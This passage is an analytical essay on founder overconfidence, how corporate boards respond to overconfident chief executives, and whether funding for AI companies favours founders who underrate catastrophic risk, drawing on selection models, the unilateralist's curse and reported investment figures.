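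Entrants in Hogarth and Karelaia's model do allow for error in their estimates. When the correlation between estimated and true skill is 0.5, a candidate halves her estimate before working out her expected profit. The overestimates in the results compare true skill with the original estimate, before this adjustment. If unbiased entrants were surveyed about their adjusted beliefs, their answers would be right on average. The model therefore explains failure among sensible people better than it explains surveys in which founders expect too much.

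One such survey, which Hogarth and Karelaia cite, covered 2,994 American entrepreneurs. 81% put their chance of success at 70% or more, but only 39% said the same of businesses like theirs. Part of that gap could be rational, since people with good private information are more likely to start a business. But a third of the entrepreneurs said they were certain to succeed, and nobody who allowed for error in their own estimate would be certain.

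Founders have some excuse for not making the correction, because it requires them to know how often similar ventures succeed and how far off their own estimates tend to be. A restaurant owner could look up the success rate for restaurants, but someone founding a new kind of company may have no such figure, although that is also a reason for her to trust her estimate less.

### Telling honest error from bias

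Both accounts predict that existing founders will be too hopeful, so to tell them apart, researchers need to measure confidence before anyone enters and include the people who later stay out. If the candidates' estimates are right on average and only the entrants' are too high, selection on error is enough to explain the difference. If the whole group is too hopeful, there was a bias before entry.

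Both accounts could easily be partly true. Suppose one in ten of the 1,000 candidates overestimates their chances by an extra 8 percentage points. About 40% of these people enter, compared with 10.6% of the others, so their share rises from 10% of candidates to 30% of founders.

A second test is to measure confidence on tasks unrelated to the venture. If a founder's error about her own plan was just bad luck, she should judge her score on a quiz as well as anyone else. But the result would depend on which kind of overconfidence the researcher measured. Li found that overestimation did not carry over between tasks, so even a biased founder might pass. Overprecision may carry over, so a founder who does not correct for error might fail even though her original estimate was honest.

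There is a little evidence of this type. Hogarth and Karelaia cite a study of entrepreneurs on a management course in which the more successful were less overprecise in an experimental task, but everyone in the study had already started a business. Landier and Thesmar found that French entrepreneurs' errors persisted, which is harder to reconcile with one-off mistakes.

*What Competition?*, a 2007 paper by Don Moore and colleagues, included people who had considered starting a firm and decided against it. Both founders and non-founders based their decisions mainly on their own competence and paid little attention to the competition. This bias need not make people too hopeful, because someone who focuses on her own weaknesses may stay out of a market full of even weaker rivals.

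Experiments can vary the conditions of entry directly. One, described in a Warwick Business School talk announcement, tested both explanations across several types of market, and the researchers concluded that confidence and fallible judgment each played a significant part. But *Overconfidence as a driver of entrepreneurial market entry decisions* (Chwolka and Raith, 2022) calls the past evidence inconclusive and argues that the effect of overconfidence on entry is ambiguous and perhaps irrelevant.

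Even overconfidence measured before entry might not come from irrationality. In *Rationally Misplaced Confidence*, Lemoine (2018) shows that people who learn rationally about their own abilities can remain overconfident on average. This happens when they work harder the more confident they are and believe that harder work exposes them more to chance. If they instead believe that harder work reliably improves results, they become underconfident.

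### What to do about it

Persuading candidates to lower their estimates should help if they are biased, but if their errors are honest, it mostly means that fewer entrants fail while more people who would have succeeded stay out. In Hogarth and Karelaia's medium-sized market, raising everyone's confidence by 0.9 standard deviations cuts the share of non-entrants who would have succeeded from 26% to 19%, but increases the failure rate among entrants from 35% to 50%. Lowering confidence has the opposite effects. Better judgment improves both figures. When the correlation between estimated and true skill rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the failure rate falls to 7% and the share of non-entrants who would have succeeded falls to 18%.

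For this reason, Hogarth and Karelaia reject the idea that society benefits from overconfident entrepreneurs. They would rather train people to judge their own skills through detailed study of an industry and practice with accurate feedback. They also advise venture capitalists to back a less confident founder occasionally. An investor who funds only confident people never finds out how the others would have done, so she can't tell whether her rule is wrong.

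For the venture, the source of the error hardly matters. A founder who thinks her chance of success is 34% when it is really 20% will make the same decision and lose the same money whether she is habitually overconfident or misread one plan.

The results change if entrants correct for error. Benoît and Dubra illustrate this with a market that has room for one firm. A firm that enters alone earns 1, but if two enter, the better one earns 1 and the other loses 3. If both firms know only that they are equally likely to be the better one, each enters half the time, and both break even on average. If they first run the pilot projects described above, an average of 1.125 firms enter instead of 1, but they still break even. If each firm wrongly believes it has a 75% chance of being better, both enter every time and each loses 1 on average. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative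 Performance* (2025) also distinguishes true overconfidence, which can do harm, from merely apparent overconfidence, which probably doesn't.

The source of a founder's error matters more once she is running the company. If she merely misread one plan, she should judge later questions about hiring or safety as well as anyone else. But a founder who habitually overrates her chances will keep doing so, and one who never allows for error in her estimates will be disappointed again whenever she picks the most promising of several options.

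## Whether boards notice and correct for overconfidence

Habitual overconfidence lasts, but data on large American companies suggest that boards seldom hold overconfidence against a candidate, and that they correct their choice mainly after a chief executive has done badly.

### Dismissal at both extremes

In Goel and Thakor's model, boards fire chief executives who turn out to be extremely overconfident or extremely unsure of their own judgment. The overconfident ones accept too many bad projects, and the unsure ones reject too many good ones.

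The earlier example of a risk-averse chief executive who chooses projects from imperfect forecasts shows when a board should fire her. Suppose the company considers 100 projects while she is in office. If her overconfidence exactly offsets her caution, she adds $83 million. If she trusts the forecasts completely, she adds $44 million, and if she thinks the forecast errors have twice their true variance, she adds only $11 million. If a typical replacement would add $75 million and changing chief executives costs $20 million, the board should fire anyone who adds less than $55 million. It would then fire a chief executive who trusts the forecasts completely or far too little, and keep one who is moderately overconfident.

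Campbell, Gallmeyer and colleagues (2011), in *CEO optimism and forced turnover*, derive the same prediction from a model of optimism and test it on 3,352 American chief executives between 1992 and 2006. Like Malmendier and Tate, they used share options to measure optimism. They classed chief executives as highly optimistic if they kept options when the shares were worth at least twice the exercise price, and as having low optimism if they cashed in options when the shares were no more than 30% above it. About 34% fell into the high group and 9% into the low group. Boards were more likely to force out chief executives in either group than those in between.

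Li and Tong, in *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection*, report that this result holds only for companies with good governance. They also applied the same cutoffs to 4,596 chief executives between 1992 and 2010. Boards forced out roughly 9% of the overconfident ones, 10% of the diffident ones and 7% of the rest. The figure for diffident chief executives represents only about 25 people, and Li and Tong found no statistically clear effect for them. The effect for overconfident ones was statistically clear but small. More than 90% of them were not fired during the period, although some will still have been in office when the data ended.

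Directors may also have been reacting to bad results without noticing the overconfidence. Among the chief executives whom boards forced out, the overconfident ones had produced lower share returns than the others, while among those who stayed until retirement, they had produced higher returns. But overconfident chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs even when Li and Tong controlled for returns and profits, so poor results don't seem to explain everything.

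Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a board pushed out a chief executive. Li and Tong count a departure as forced if the chief executive was under 59, had not died and did not stay on the board. By these rules, a 50-year-old who left for a better job counts as fired, while a 62-year-old whom the directors eased out may count as retired. In *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, Jenter and Lewellen (2020) estimate that between 38% and 55% of departures would not have happened if the company had performed well. That is far more than researchers usually class as forced, so boards probably push out chief executives more often than the dismissal figures suggest.

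### Who replaces an overconfident chief executive

If boards fire chief executives partly for overconfidence, we would expect them to avoid choosing overconfident successors. Li and Tong tested this with 1,063 successions, 707 after retirements and 356 after forced departures. The table covers the successions in which the departing chief executive was overconfident.

| Share who were overconfident | After a retirement | After a forced departure |
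|---|---|---|
| Senior managers at the company | 49.5% | 43.4% |
| Successors promoted from inside | 60.3% (144 of 239) | 39.8% (43 of 108) |
| Successors hired from outside | 45.8% (11 of 24) | 18.4% (7 of 38) |
| All successors | 59% | 34% |

When a CEO retired, an overconfident senior manager was about 1.6 times as likely to get the job as a colleague who was neither overconfident nor diffident. When a CEO was forced out, overconfident managers had no advantage, and boards hired from outside more often.

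But 34% is almost the same as the share of all chief executives in the data who were overconfident, 35%. Boards that had just fired an overconfident leader were therefore about as likely as other boards to choose another one.

Li and Tong think the boards had too few other candidates to choose from. Chief executives tend to hire people who think as they do, so an overconfident one leaves behind an overconfident team. At companies that had fired an overconfident chief executive, 43% of senior managers were overconfident, compared with 23% in Li and Tong's wider data. This would explain why outside hires changed the pattern most, although seven people out of 38 is weak evidence.

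The options test may also have created part of the pattern. Suppose a company grants its managers options at $20 a share. Anyone who keeps them after the price rises to $45 can count as overconfident, but if the price never passes $30, nobody can, whatever they believe. Managers at the same company hold options on the same shares over mostly the same period, so after a long rise the chief executive and her successor may both look overconfident. Boards usually fire chief executives after the shares have done badly, which makes the successor less likely to be classified as overconfident. Li and Tong classified people by their behaviour over several years, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

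They also found that companies that fired an overconfident chief executive invested significantly less afterwards, relative to their industry, while those whose overconfident chief executive retired did not change much. This is consistent with boards correcting a mistake, but a company in enough trouble to fire its leader would often have cut spending anyway.

Other research is mixed. Li and Tong cite a study by Choi and colleagues of companies in several countries, which found that boards were more likely to fire overconfident chief executives, whatever the quality of governance, but disproportionately chose overconfident successors. Campbell (2014), in *CEO optimism and the board's choice of successor*, argues that boards learn the right level of optimism more quickly from success than from failure. He found that boards, especially reputable and independent ones, tended to replace a moderately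 optimistic chief executive with another. This fits his argument, but a board would also do this if it simply wanted continuity after a good run.

### Confidence measured before the appointment

In *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection*, Banerjee, Dai and colleagues (2014) measured confidence before the appointment so that they wouldn't mistake confidence gained in office for an effect of selection. American companies report the pay and options of several top executives, so the researchers could apply the options test to both the winner and the candidates the board passed over. They couldn't have used press coverage, another common measure, because newspapers seldom write about executives below the CEO.

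They started with 3,188 changes of chief executive between 1994 and 2011 and looked most closely at 1,907 of them. They compared each candidate only with colleagues at the same company, controlling for tenure, position and pay. Overconfident candidates were more likely to get the job. These colleagues had mostly experienced the same rises and falls in the share price, so the share price is less likely to explain this result than it is in Li and Tong's comparison between companies. Companies with more overconfident executives were also less likely to hire from outside.

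This is good evidence that leaders do not acquire all their confidence in office. It is weaker evidence for Goel and Thakor's account, because the options test measures optimism about the company's shares, not misjudged risk. An optimistic executive might be promoted because she works harder or speaks more persuasively. She might also hold her options because she correctly expects the company to do well, in which case the board is promoting someone with good judgment.

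### Luck taken for skill

*Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* (2020) suggests that boards sometimes mistake luck for skill. Overconfident executives were more likely to become chief executive at companies with busy or entrenched boards. Busy directors have many other commitments, often seats on other companies' boards. Entrenched directors are hard for shareholders to remove, for example because only some of them face election each year.

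An attentive board that could see how much risk each candidate had taken could choose better, even without knowing anything about their beliefs. In the bell-curve version of the promotion contest, the board should attribute half of the gap between an ordinary manager's result and the average to ability, but only a fifth of an overconfident manager's, because her luck varies twice as widely. If the overconfident manager beats the average by $5 million and an ordinary colleague beats it by $3 million, the best estimate is that her ability is worth $1 million more than average and his is worth $1.5 million more, so the board should promote him.

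If the board made this adjustment for every candidate in a field of 20, the overconfident manager's chance of winning would fall from 13% to about 1%. That is less than the 5% she would have if every candidate were equally likely to win, because a noisy record seldom gives a board strong reason to prefer anyone. The adjustment would also work against a manager who had knowingly taken the same risk, even though she had made no mistake.

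How much boards correct for overconfidence depends heavily on what directors learn about how a result was achieved. A busy director may see only the profit figure, while one with more time might ask whether a division's good year came from a hundred ordinary customers or from one large contract that nearly fell through. Guenzel and Malmendier list better selection methods among the important questions for future research, and this kind of enquiry seems an obvious place to start.

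The results on entrenched boards have other possible explanations. The 2014 draft points out that secure directors can ignore short-term falls in the share price, so they may be more willing to back an innovative leader. If they were choosing badly, we would also expect their companies to lose value afterwards, but the draft found no significant change in value when companies with entrenched or busy boards appointed overconfident executives. Some of the preference was probably deliberate. Companies that had made many acquisitions tended to pick overconfident executives, who are more likely to continue making them.

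### How groups respond to candidates' claims

Laboratory groups' choices are easier to assess than boards' choices, because the experimenter knows how good each candidate is. In *The emergence of male leadership in competitive environments*, Reuben, Rey-Biel, Sapienza and Zingales (2012) had groups choose a leader to compete against the leaders of other groups. Everyone had already done the task used in the contest, so the researchers could compare each group's choice with the candidates' actual performance.

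Groups chose women as leaders much less often than the women's past performance justified. The main reason was men's greater overconfidence about their own past performance, rather than any greater willingness to exaggerate to the group or stronger response to money. The groups evidently did not discount these inflated beliefs enough to choose leaders on merit.

A group can discount everyone's claims and still choose wrongly. Suppose one candidate solved ten problems and remembers solving eleven, while another solved nine and remembers solving twelve. If the group cuts every claim by a fifth to allow for exaggeration, it will credit them with 8.8 and 9.6, and the weaker candidate will still win. To choose correctly, the group would have to know which candidate overestimated more. Looking for signs of lying wouldn't help, since both believe what they are saying.

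Boards have years to observe candidates and can check their claims against the accounts, so they should do better than strangers in a laboratory. But the experiment used a simple task with a clear score, whereas directors have to judge whether someone can run a company, for which there is no such score.

### Boards that want confidence

Some boards may notice overconfidence and choose it anyway. Li and Tong found that 45% of retiring chief executives in innovative industries were overconfident, compared with 34% elsewhere. They call an industry innovative if its spending on research and development, relative to its assets, was above the median in more than half the years they studied. They conclude that innovative companies favour overconfident chief executives, on the theory that such people are better suited to risky and difficult projects.

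Their counts allow a closer look at who was fired and who was promoted.

| | Innovative industries | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Forced departures among overconfident chief executives who left | 35% (52 of 148) | 36% (94 of 261) |
| Forced departures among the other chief executives who left | 40% (76 of 192) | 29% (134 of 462) |
| Overconfident senior managers, where the chief executive retired | 33.7% | 24.6% |
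| Overconfident successors promoted from inside after a retirement | 43.6% | 37.0% |

The first two rows support Li and Tong's conclusion. Outside the innovative industries, overconfident chief executives who left were more likely to have been forced out than other departing chief executives. Within the innovative industries, they were slightly less likely to have been forced out, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

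Innovative companies, however, may attract and tolerate overconfident people without especially favouring them for promotion. They had more overconfident chief executives largely because they already had more overconfident managers. The share who were overconfident was about 10 percentage points higher among successors than among managers at innovative companies, and about 12 points higher at other companies. Banerjee and colleagues likewise found that slow-growing, less innovative and lower-risk companies were more likely to select overconfident executives. They suggest that such companies wanted a change of direction, and large, low-risk companies did become more valuable after appointing an overconfident executive.

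A board's preference also depends on how much an overconfident leader's mistakes harm the company. Goel and Thakor argue that penalties for imprecise disclosure should shift boards away from overconfident candidates, because these candidates gather too little information before acting. They were referring to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US law that made executives more directly accountable for what their companies tell investors.

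The earlier project had a 30% chance of losing $20 million. An overconfident chief executive put that chance at 5% and refused to pay $2 million for a study, which cost the company $4 million on average. Suppose the company would also pay a $10 million penalty if it told investors the project would succeed and the project failed. She would value the study at $1.5 million and still refuse it. Her refusal would then cost the company $7 million on average, giving the board a stronger reason to choose someone else.

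A penalty above $20 million would make even her pay for the study. Large penalties can therefore improve a leader's behaviour directly, while smaller ones work only if the board anticipates the cost when it appoints a leader. In either case, the company may invest less in projects. Goel and Thakor predict that the law would have this effect and would also give investors more precise information.

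### When nobody can dismiss the leader

In Li and Tong's 1,063 successions, about 38% of the departing chief executives were overconfident, compared with about 33% of their successors. Boards therefore corrected somewhat for overconfidence, nearly always after forced departures. But the successors were still more often overconfident than senior managers in general, for whom the figure was 23%. This may be partly because the people who became chief executive had more years in which the options test could class them as overconfident.

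None of this applies directly to a founder whom nobody can dismiss. Some founders hold shares with extra votes. If a founder owns 10% of the company and each of her shares has ten votes while everyone else's has one, she holds 53% of the votes (100 of every 190). She can usually replace any director who might want to fire her, so even if she was the wrong choice, she can stay as long as she wants.

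Banerjee and colleagues' method would not work for first-time founders either, because it needs candidates who have worked for years at companies that report their pay. Early investors also choose between companies, each with its own leader.

Investors can refuse to give a founder more money, which is the closest they can come to dismissing her. But that works only if she needs the money and nobody else will provide it. As Miller's argument implies, a few unusually optimistic investors may be enough to keep her funded, at least while the sums are modest. Investors who put in larger amounts can ask for board seats or the right to veto some decisions, which can restrain her without removing her. A founder with many willing investors is in a strong position to refuse such terms.

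Even a board with full power to dismiss an overconfident founder might not do so in time. Boards mostly fire chief executives after poor results, which works for mistakes that show up gradually in profits or the share price. But a manager who sells flood insurance can have good results every year until a flood comes. If a founder underrates a danger of that kind, her company may look successful for years, and her directors will have little reason to think anything needs correcting.

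## Whether AI funding should favour founders who underrate catastrophe

A board is unlikely to correct a founder who underrates a rare disaster, so it matters whether AI companies start out with such founders. Some writers think this is inevitable, because anyone who took the danger seriously would not have started an AI company. Others think worry about AI can itself be a reason to start one.

### Who starts an AI company

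Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warned against superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, years before today's leading AI companies existed. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that people who understood the threat "simply didn't start AI companies". They argue that the people who did had found some way to convince themselves that everything would be fine.

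Their evidence is mostly personal. They say in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, another page of the companion, that they spoke to Sam Altman and Elon Musk before the two co-founded OpenAI, and told them the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also say that some people in 2015 already thought a superintelligence might be hard to make safe, and that none of those people founded OpenAI.

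Yudkowsky and Soares expect the head of any bold new company to overestimate its chances, because people who do so are more likely to start one. They don't think AI founders are unusually reckless, and they say AI differs mainly in how much damage a failure would do. Another explanation they offer is that AI researchers may have become used to risks that older professions would never accept. They note that bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. They also suggest that some founders may repeat frightening numbers without really believing them, in which case a high stated estimate would be poor evidence of what they expect. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly mentions the human tendency to "wear blinders" to see oneself as doing good.

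The claim that founders convinced themselves the danger is small assumes that it is as great as Yudkowsky and Soares think. If it isn't, a founder with a low estimate may have judged the evidence better than they did. Critics tell Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu that their work will destroy the world, but *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) rejects the case for doom on its merits. It's hard to call their low estimate self-deception without first settling that argument.

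There is also no comparison group. To show that worry kept people out, a researcher would need estimates from people who could have started an AI company but decided not to, and a few remembered conversations can't provide those.

The argument is also about who enters the field, and it would hold even if investors ignored founders' beliefs. But investors do narrow the range of views among funded founders, because someone who concludes that nobody should build superintelligence has no AI company to offer them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people who took this position in 2015 met with little sympathy. They suspect that executives who called AI a world-ending issue but still planned to build it could raise tens of millions of dollars.

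### When any one actor can proceed

The unilateralist's curse leads to a similar prediction even if nobody deceives herself. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everybody. All the members want what is best for everyone, and each acts if she estimates that the step would do more good than harm. A harmful step will therefore happen if even one member overestimates its value enough to think it beneficial.

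Let V be the true value of the step. Each person's estimate is V plus an independent error that averages zero. If F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, each person holds back with probability F(−V), and all N people hold back with probability F(−V) multiplied by itself N times. So

chance that somebody acts = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the step has a value of −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

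| People who could act | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

In a group of 20, an average of about 17 people will judge the step correctly, but it will almost certainly happen anyway. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, given what all the other bidders thought the item was worth.

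In 1859, Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. He thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they became a national pest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that AI development may follow the same pattern, with the least cautious actor determining the outcome.

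Bostrom and colleagues also discuss a problem with polling only the people who are able to act. Some others are unable to act only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and so never acquired the means. A vote that leaves them out will lean towards going ahead. By the same reasoning, if the heads of all the frontier AI developers agreed that the risk was acceptable, their agreement would be weak evidence that it was, because people who disagreed may never have built such a company.

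The curse is weaker if people's errors are correlated, as AI founders' may be, since they read much of the same material and talk to one another. If all 20 people made exactly the same error, the chance that somebody acts would stay at 16%. People who know about the curse can also allow for it by requiring a higher estimate before they act. Suppose such steps are neutral on average, and their true values vary as widely as people's errors. A person who alone can act should go ahead if her estimate is above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that with two people, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* similarly argues that people who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the problem.

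*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone have often done a great deal of good, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede this may be so. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have held people back too much in the past. History also can't include an action that killed everyone, so a good record is weak evidence about risks of that kind.

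Two other assumptions of the model fit AI companies poorly. One is that everyone acts for the common good, but founders can also become rich. The other is that each person can act alone, whereas a founder needs a great deal of other people's money. If investors refused to fund anyone who underrated the danger, the most optimistic founder could not proceed.

### What an investor stands to gain

Investors have less reason to refuse founders who underrate catastrophe than one might expect. Suppose a stake in an AI company has a 20% chance of returning 20 times its value, and otherwise returns nothing. Without catastrophic risk, the investor gets back 4 times her money on average. If a catastrophe would wipe out all investments, a 10% risk lowers this to 20 × 20% × 90%, or 3.6, and a 25% risk lowers it to 3.

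| Catastrophic risk | Average return on the stake | Average value of the same money kept in cash |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 25% | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 0.25 |

The stake is worth four times as much as the cash in every row, because a catastrophe would make both worthless. An investor who correctly puts the risk at 25% will therefore make the same choice as one who thinks AI is perfectly safe, unless the risk makes her prefer to spend her money now.

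*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) reaches a related result for public shares. In the model, households buy AI shares partly as insurance against losing their income to AI, which makes those shares more expensive than others. The shares pay out only if humanity survives, so a higher chance of extinction narrows the price gap, but doesn't close it unless extinction is certain. Chen explains in the preface that AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper, and admits an error in a different result. If the model is right, some people will invest in AI companies because they fear losing their income to AI.

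Investors who ignore catastrophic risk select founders for their willingness to proceed, not for their beliefs. This can still put many people with low estimates of the risk in charge. Suppose 100 people could found an AI company, and half of them think the risk is high. If all 50 unworried people are willing to go ahead but only 10 of the worried people are, 83% of the willing founders will be unworried. If 40 of the worried people are willing, the figure falls to 56%. This share therefore depends mostly on how many worried people go ahead anyway, which investors don't control.

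Investors may also prefer founders who take fewer precautions, even if they don't care what those founders believe. Suppose a fast company has a 20% chance of success and creates a 25% risk of catastrophe, while a careful one has a 15% chance of success and creates a 10% risk. An investor would fund the fast company because it returns 3.0 times her money on average, compared with 2.7 times for the careful one. She would choose the careful company only if its chance of success were above 16.7%. A founder who underrates the danger is more likely to run a fast company, but so is a founder who understands it and doesn't mind.

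The calculation changes if catastrophe mostly happens when a company succeeds, for example because only very powerful AI is dangerous. If a 10% risk falls entirely within the 20% of cases in which the company would have paid off, the average return is 20 × (20% − 10%), or 2.0, instead of 3.6. Once the risk is above about 16%, the investor would do better keeping her cash. A founder who persuades investors that the risk is low would then have an advantage, and one who sincerely believes it might be the most persuasive. This is probably the best reason to expect investors to favour low estimates directly, but it requires them to take the risk seriously enough to include it in their calculations.

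The investor's calculation also leaves out nearly everyone who would be harmed. Suppose her money raises the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. Her own chance of dying rises by one in a thousand, which she may accept for a large expected profit, but among eight billion people that increase amounts to eight million expected deaths. In the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), somebody who cared about all of humanity would tolerate a one-off risk of extinction at the moment AI takes over only if it were below 0.28%.

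There is little evidence on whether investors consider catastrophe. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles by type of AI risk and checked whether American companies' exposure to each type of news was related to their share returns. Only exposure to news classed as about misinformation was reliably related to returns, and the peaks in that news mostly reflected changes in AI policy. Shen couldn't test news about the safety of AI systems because the articles produced no usable measure of it.

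Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provided a more direct case when it sold shares to the public in late 2026. Its prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. Investors still paid $83 a share, above the original range of $70 to $78, and the company raised over $107 billion including a private sale, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares closed their first day 17% above that price, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

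Investors who believed the warning could have bought the shares anyway, for the reasons in the table. But many may have skipped it as legal boilerplate, and nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without it. The Korea Times reported doubts about the AI sector, but these were about the cost of infrastructure and whether profits would cover it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the prospectus plays down the danger and mentions existential risk only briefly. So the sale shows that a company can disclose catastrophic risk and still raise enormous sums, but not that investors had weighed the risk.

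### Founders who expect others to build anyway

A founder who thinks catastrophe is fairly likely may still enter the field because she thinks somebody will build dangerous AI whatever she does. Suppose she puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% if she stays out and 20% if she enters, because she would be more careful than her rivals and might persuade them to follow her example. If she enters and her estimates are right, she has reduced the risk and isn't overconfident.

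Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, works out this reasoning for two rivals racing to build AI as capable as people at every mental task. The winner takes everything of value, and a catastrophe harms both equally. Let V be the value of the AI, I the cost of building it and D the damage from a catastrophe. The AI turns out safe with probability s if the founder builds it and r if her rival does. Her payoffs are

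if she goes first: s × V − (1 − s) × D − I

if her rival goes first: −(1 − r) × D

If both are equally careful, the damage term is the same in both lines and drops out when she compares them. A worse catastrophe then gives her no extra reason to hold back, because holding back doesn't protect her from it. If she thinks she is more careful, the advantage of going first is

s × V − I + D × (s − r)

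Tan calls the last part the saviour premium. It grows with D, so the founder who fears catastrophe most has the strongest reason to race.

Suppose V and I are both 100, and a founder thinks her AI would be safe 80% of the time and her rival's 75%. If a catastrophe would do damage of 200, the total is 80 − 100 + 10, or −10, and she stays out. If it would do damage of 1,000, the total is 80 − 100 + 50, or 30, and she enters. This is the reverse of Yudkowsky and Soares's account, in which people who took the danger seriously stayed out.

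Her decision now depends on how much safer she really is than her rival. If she is no more careful, the total with damage of 1,000 is −25, and she should have stayed out. She needs an advantage of about 2.3 percentage points to break even, and nobody can measure such a difference before the AI exists. She may overestimate her ability to make AI safer, and a survey of founders' estimates of catastrophe would not reveal this overconfidence.

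The mistake is also easy to make, since the belief is flattering, profitable and appealing to investors. Hindustan Times, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus suggests the company is best placed to deal with AI risk.

A new company could also make AI less safe by causing every company to launch sooner. In Tan's model, the chance that AI is safe rises with the time spent on safety research. With a learning rate of 0.16 a year, it is 80% after ten years and 72% after eight. If the new company shortened everyone's research time from ten years to eight, the chance of safe AI would fall by about eight points, more than the five points the founder hoped to gain.

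The unilateralist's curse can then return in another form. Suppose one more company would raise the risk by 2 points, and each of five possible founders estimates her effect with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 4 points. Each has a 31% chance of wrongly concluding that she would reduce the risk, so there is an 84% chance that at least one will enter. Those who enter believe, on average, that they are cutting the risk by about 2.6 points. Founders are again selected for their error, but this time the error is about their own effect on safety, and all five may agree that catastrophe is likely.

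Tan treats the saviour premium as an instance of the unilateralist's curse. Strictly, it falls outside Bostrom and colleagues' model. The model assumes that a step has the same value whoever takes it, but a founder who hopes to save everyone enters because she thinks it matters a great deal who builds the AI.

Tan's argument also assumes that the rival is certain to go ahead. If the rival would stop when the founder stopped, holding back would spare them both the risk. Tan cites a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which rivals can settle on restraint before a race begins, as long as the harm from unsafe AI is greater than the advantage of being first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a country that gives enough weight to catastrophe could even have an interest in pausing while a rival races. The paper is about states, and a founder has far less influence over what others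 do. But if she thought that staying out would lower the risk from 25% to 15%, perhaps because others would feel less rushed, the same concern for humanity would keep her out.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this is why people entered. They say AI researchers now cite China as a reason, but did not when OpenAI began. They argue that somebody who thought both outcomes were likely to be horrible would at least suggest an international treaty. One way to check a founder's reasons is therefore to ask whether she wants everyone to stop, including her own company. She should if she entered only because others would build AI anyway, but she has no reason to if she thinks AI will turn out well.

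A founder may also race because she expects to win. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that someone who believes she will win may rationally prefer a race to an agreement that limits everybody, although no competitor can know she will win. Investors have good reason to look for confidence about winning, since their return depends on whether the founder wins. A founder could easily be confident about winning but not about safety, or the reverse.

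### When worry attracts money

Some of the earliest money for AI companies seems to have come from people who feared the technology. A Salon article (2024) argues that those who warned most loudly about AI were disproportionately responsible for starting and sustaining the race to build it. Its first example is a co-founder of Skype. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's suspicion about the executives of 2015, since they describe funders who may have believed in the danger more sincerely than the people they funded.

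Unlike an ordinary investor, a worried donor chooses the careful company over the fast one, because she wants to reduce the risk from 25% to 10% and doesn't mind a lower return. She therefore favours founders who have, or say they have, high estimates of the risk, though she can't easily check whether they mean it. Her choice also doesn't help if her money speeds up the race by more than the founder's care slows it down.

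Worried funders once supplied tens of millions of dollars, but Anthropic's share sale raised thousands of times as much, and few people have that much to give away. Worried donors could influence who got started, but later rounds depend on investors who want a return. Lovely reports in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* that even concerned leaders have begun to play down the risk of extinction under pressure from investors and regulators. Pressure from investors has not silenced everyone, though. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive promised to take as long as necessary to make sure its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

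Customers may reward safety even if investors don't think about it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster. If being careful raised the careful company's chance of success in the earlier example from 15% to 18%, it would return 3.2 times the investor's money, more than the fast company.

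*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. The figures can't show how much of that growth came from safety, because customers may have bought the models mainly for what they can do.

Customers can only pay for safety they notice. A business will soon drop a model that deletes its files, but it can't tell whether a model that behaves well today comes from a line of research with a 1% or a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. The two kinds of safety may overlap a good deal, since a company that can't control a weak model is unlikely to control a powerful one, but customers don't reward precautions that only matter later.

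Accidents short of catastrophe can still hurt investors. According to Boston 25 News in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic's prospectus warns that a serious safety incident at any frontier AI developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business. This gives investors a reason to want some precautions. But it also means that a careless rival's accident could hurt a careful company, which weakens the reward for being careful.

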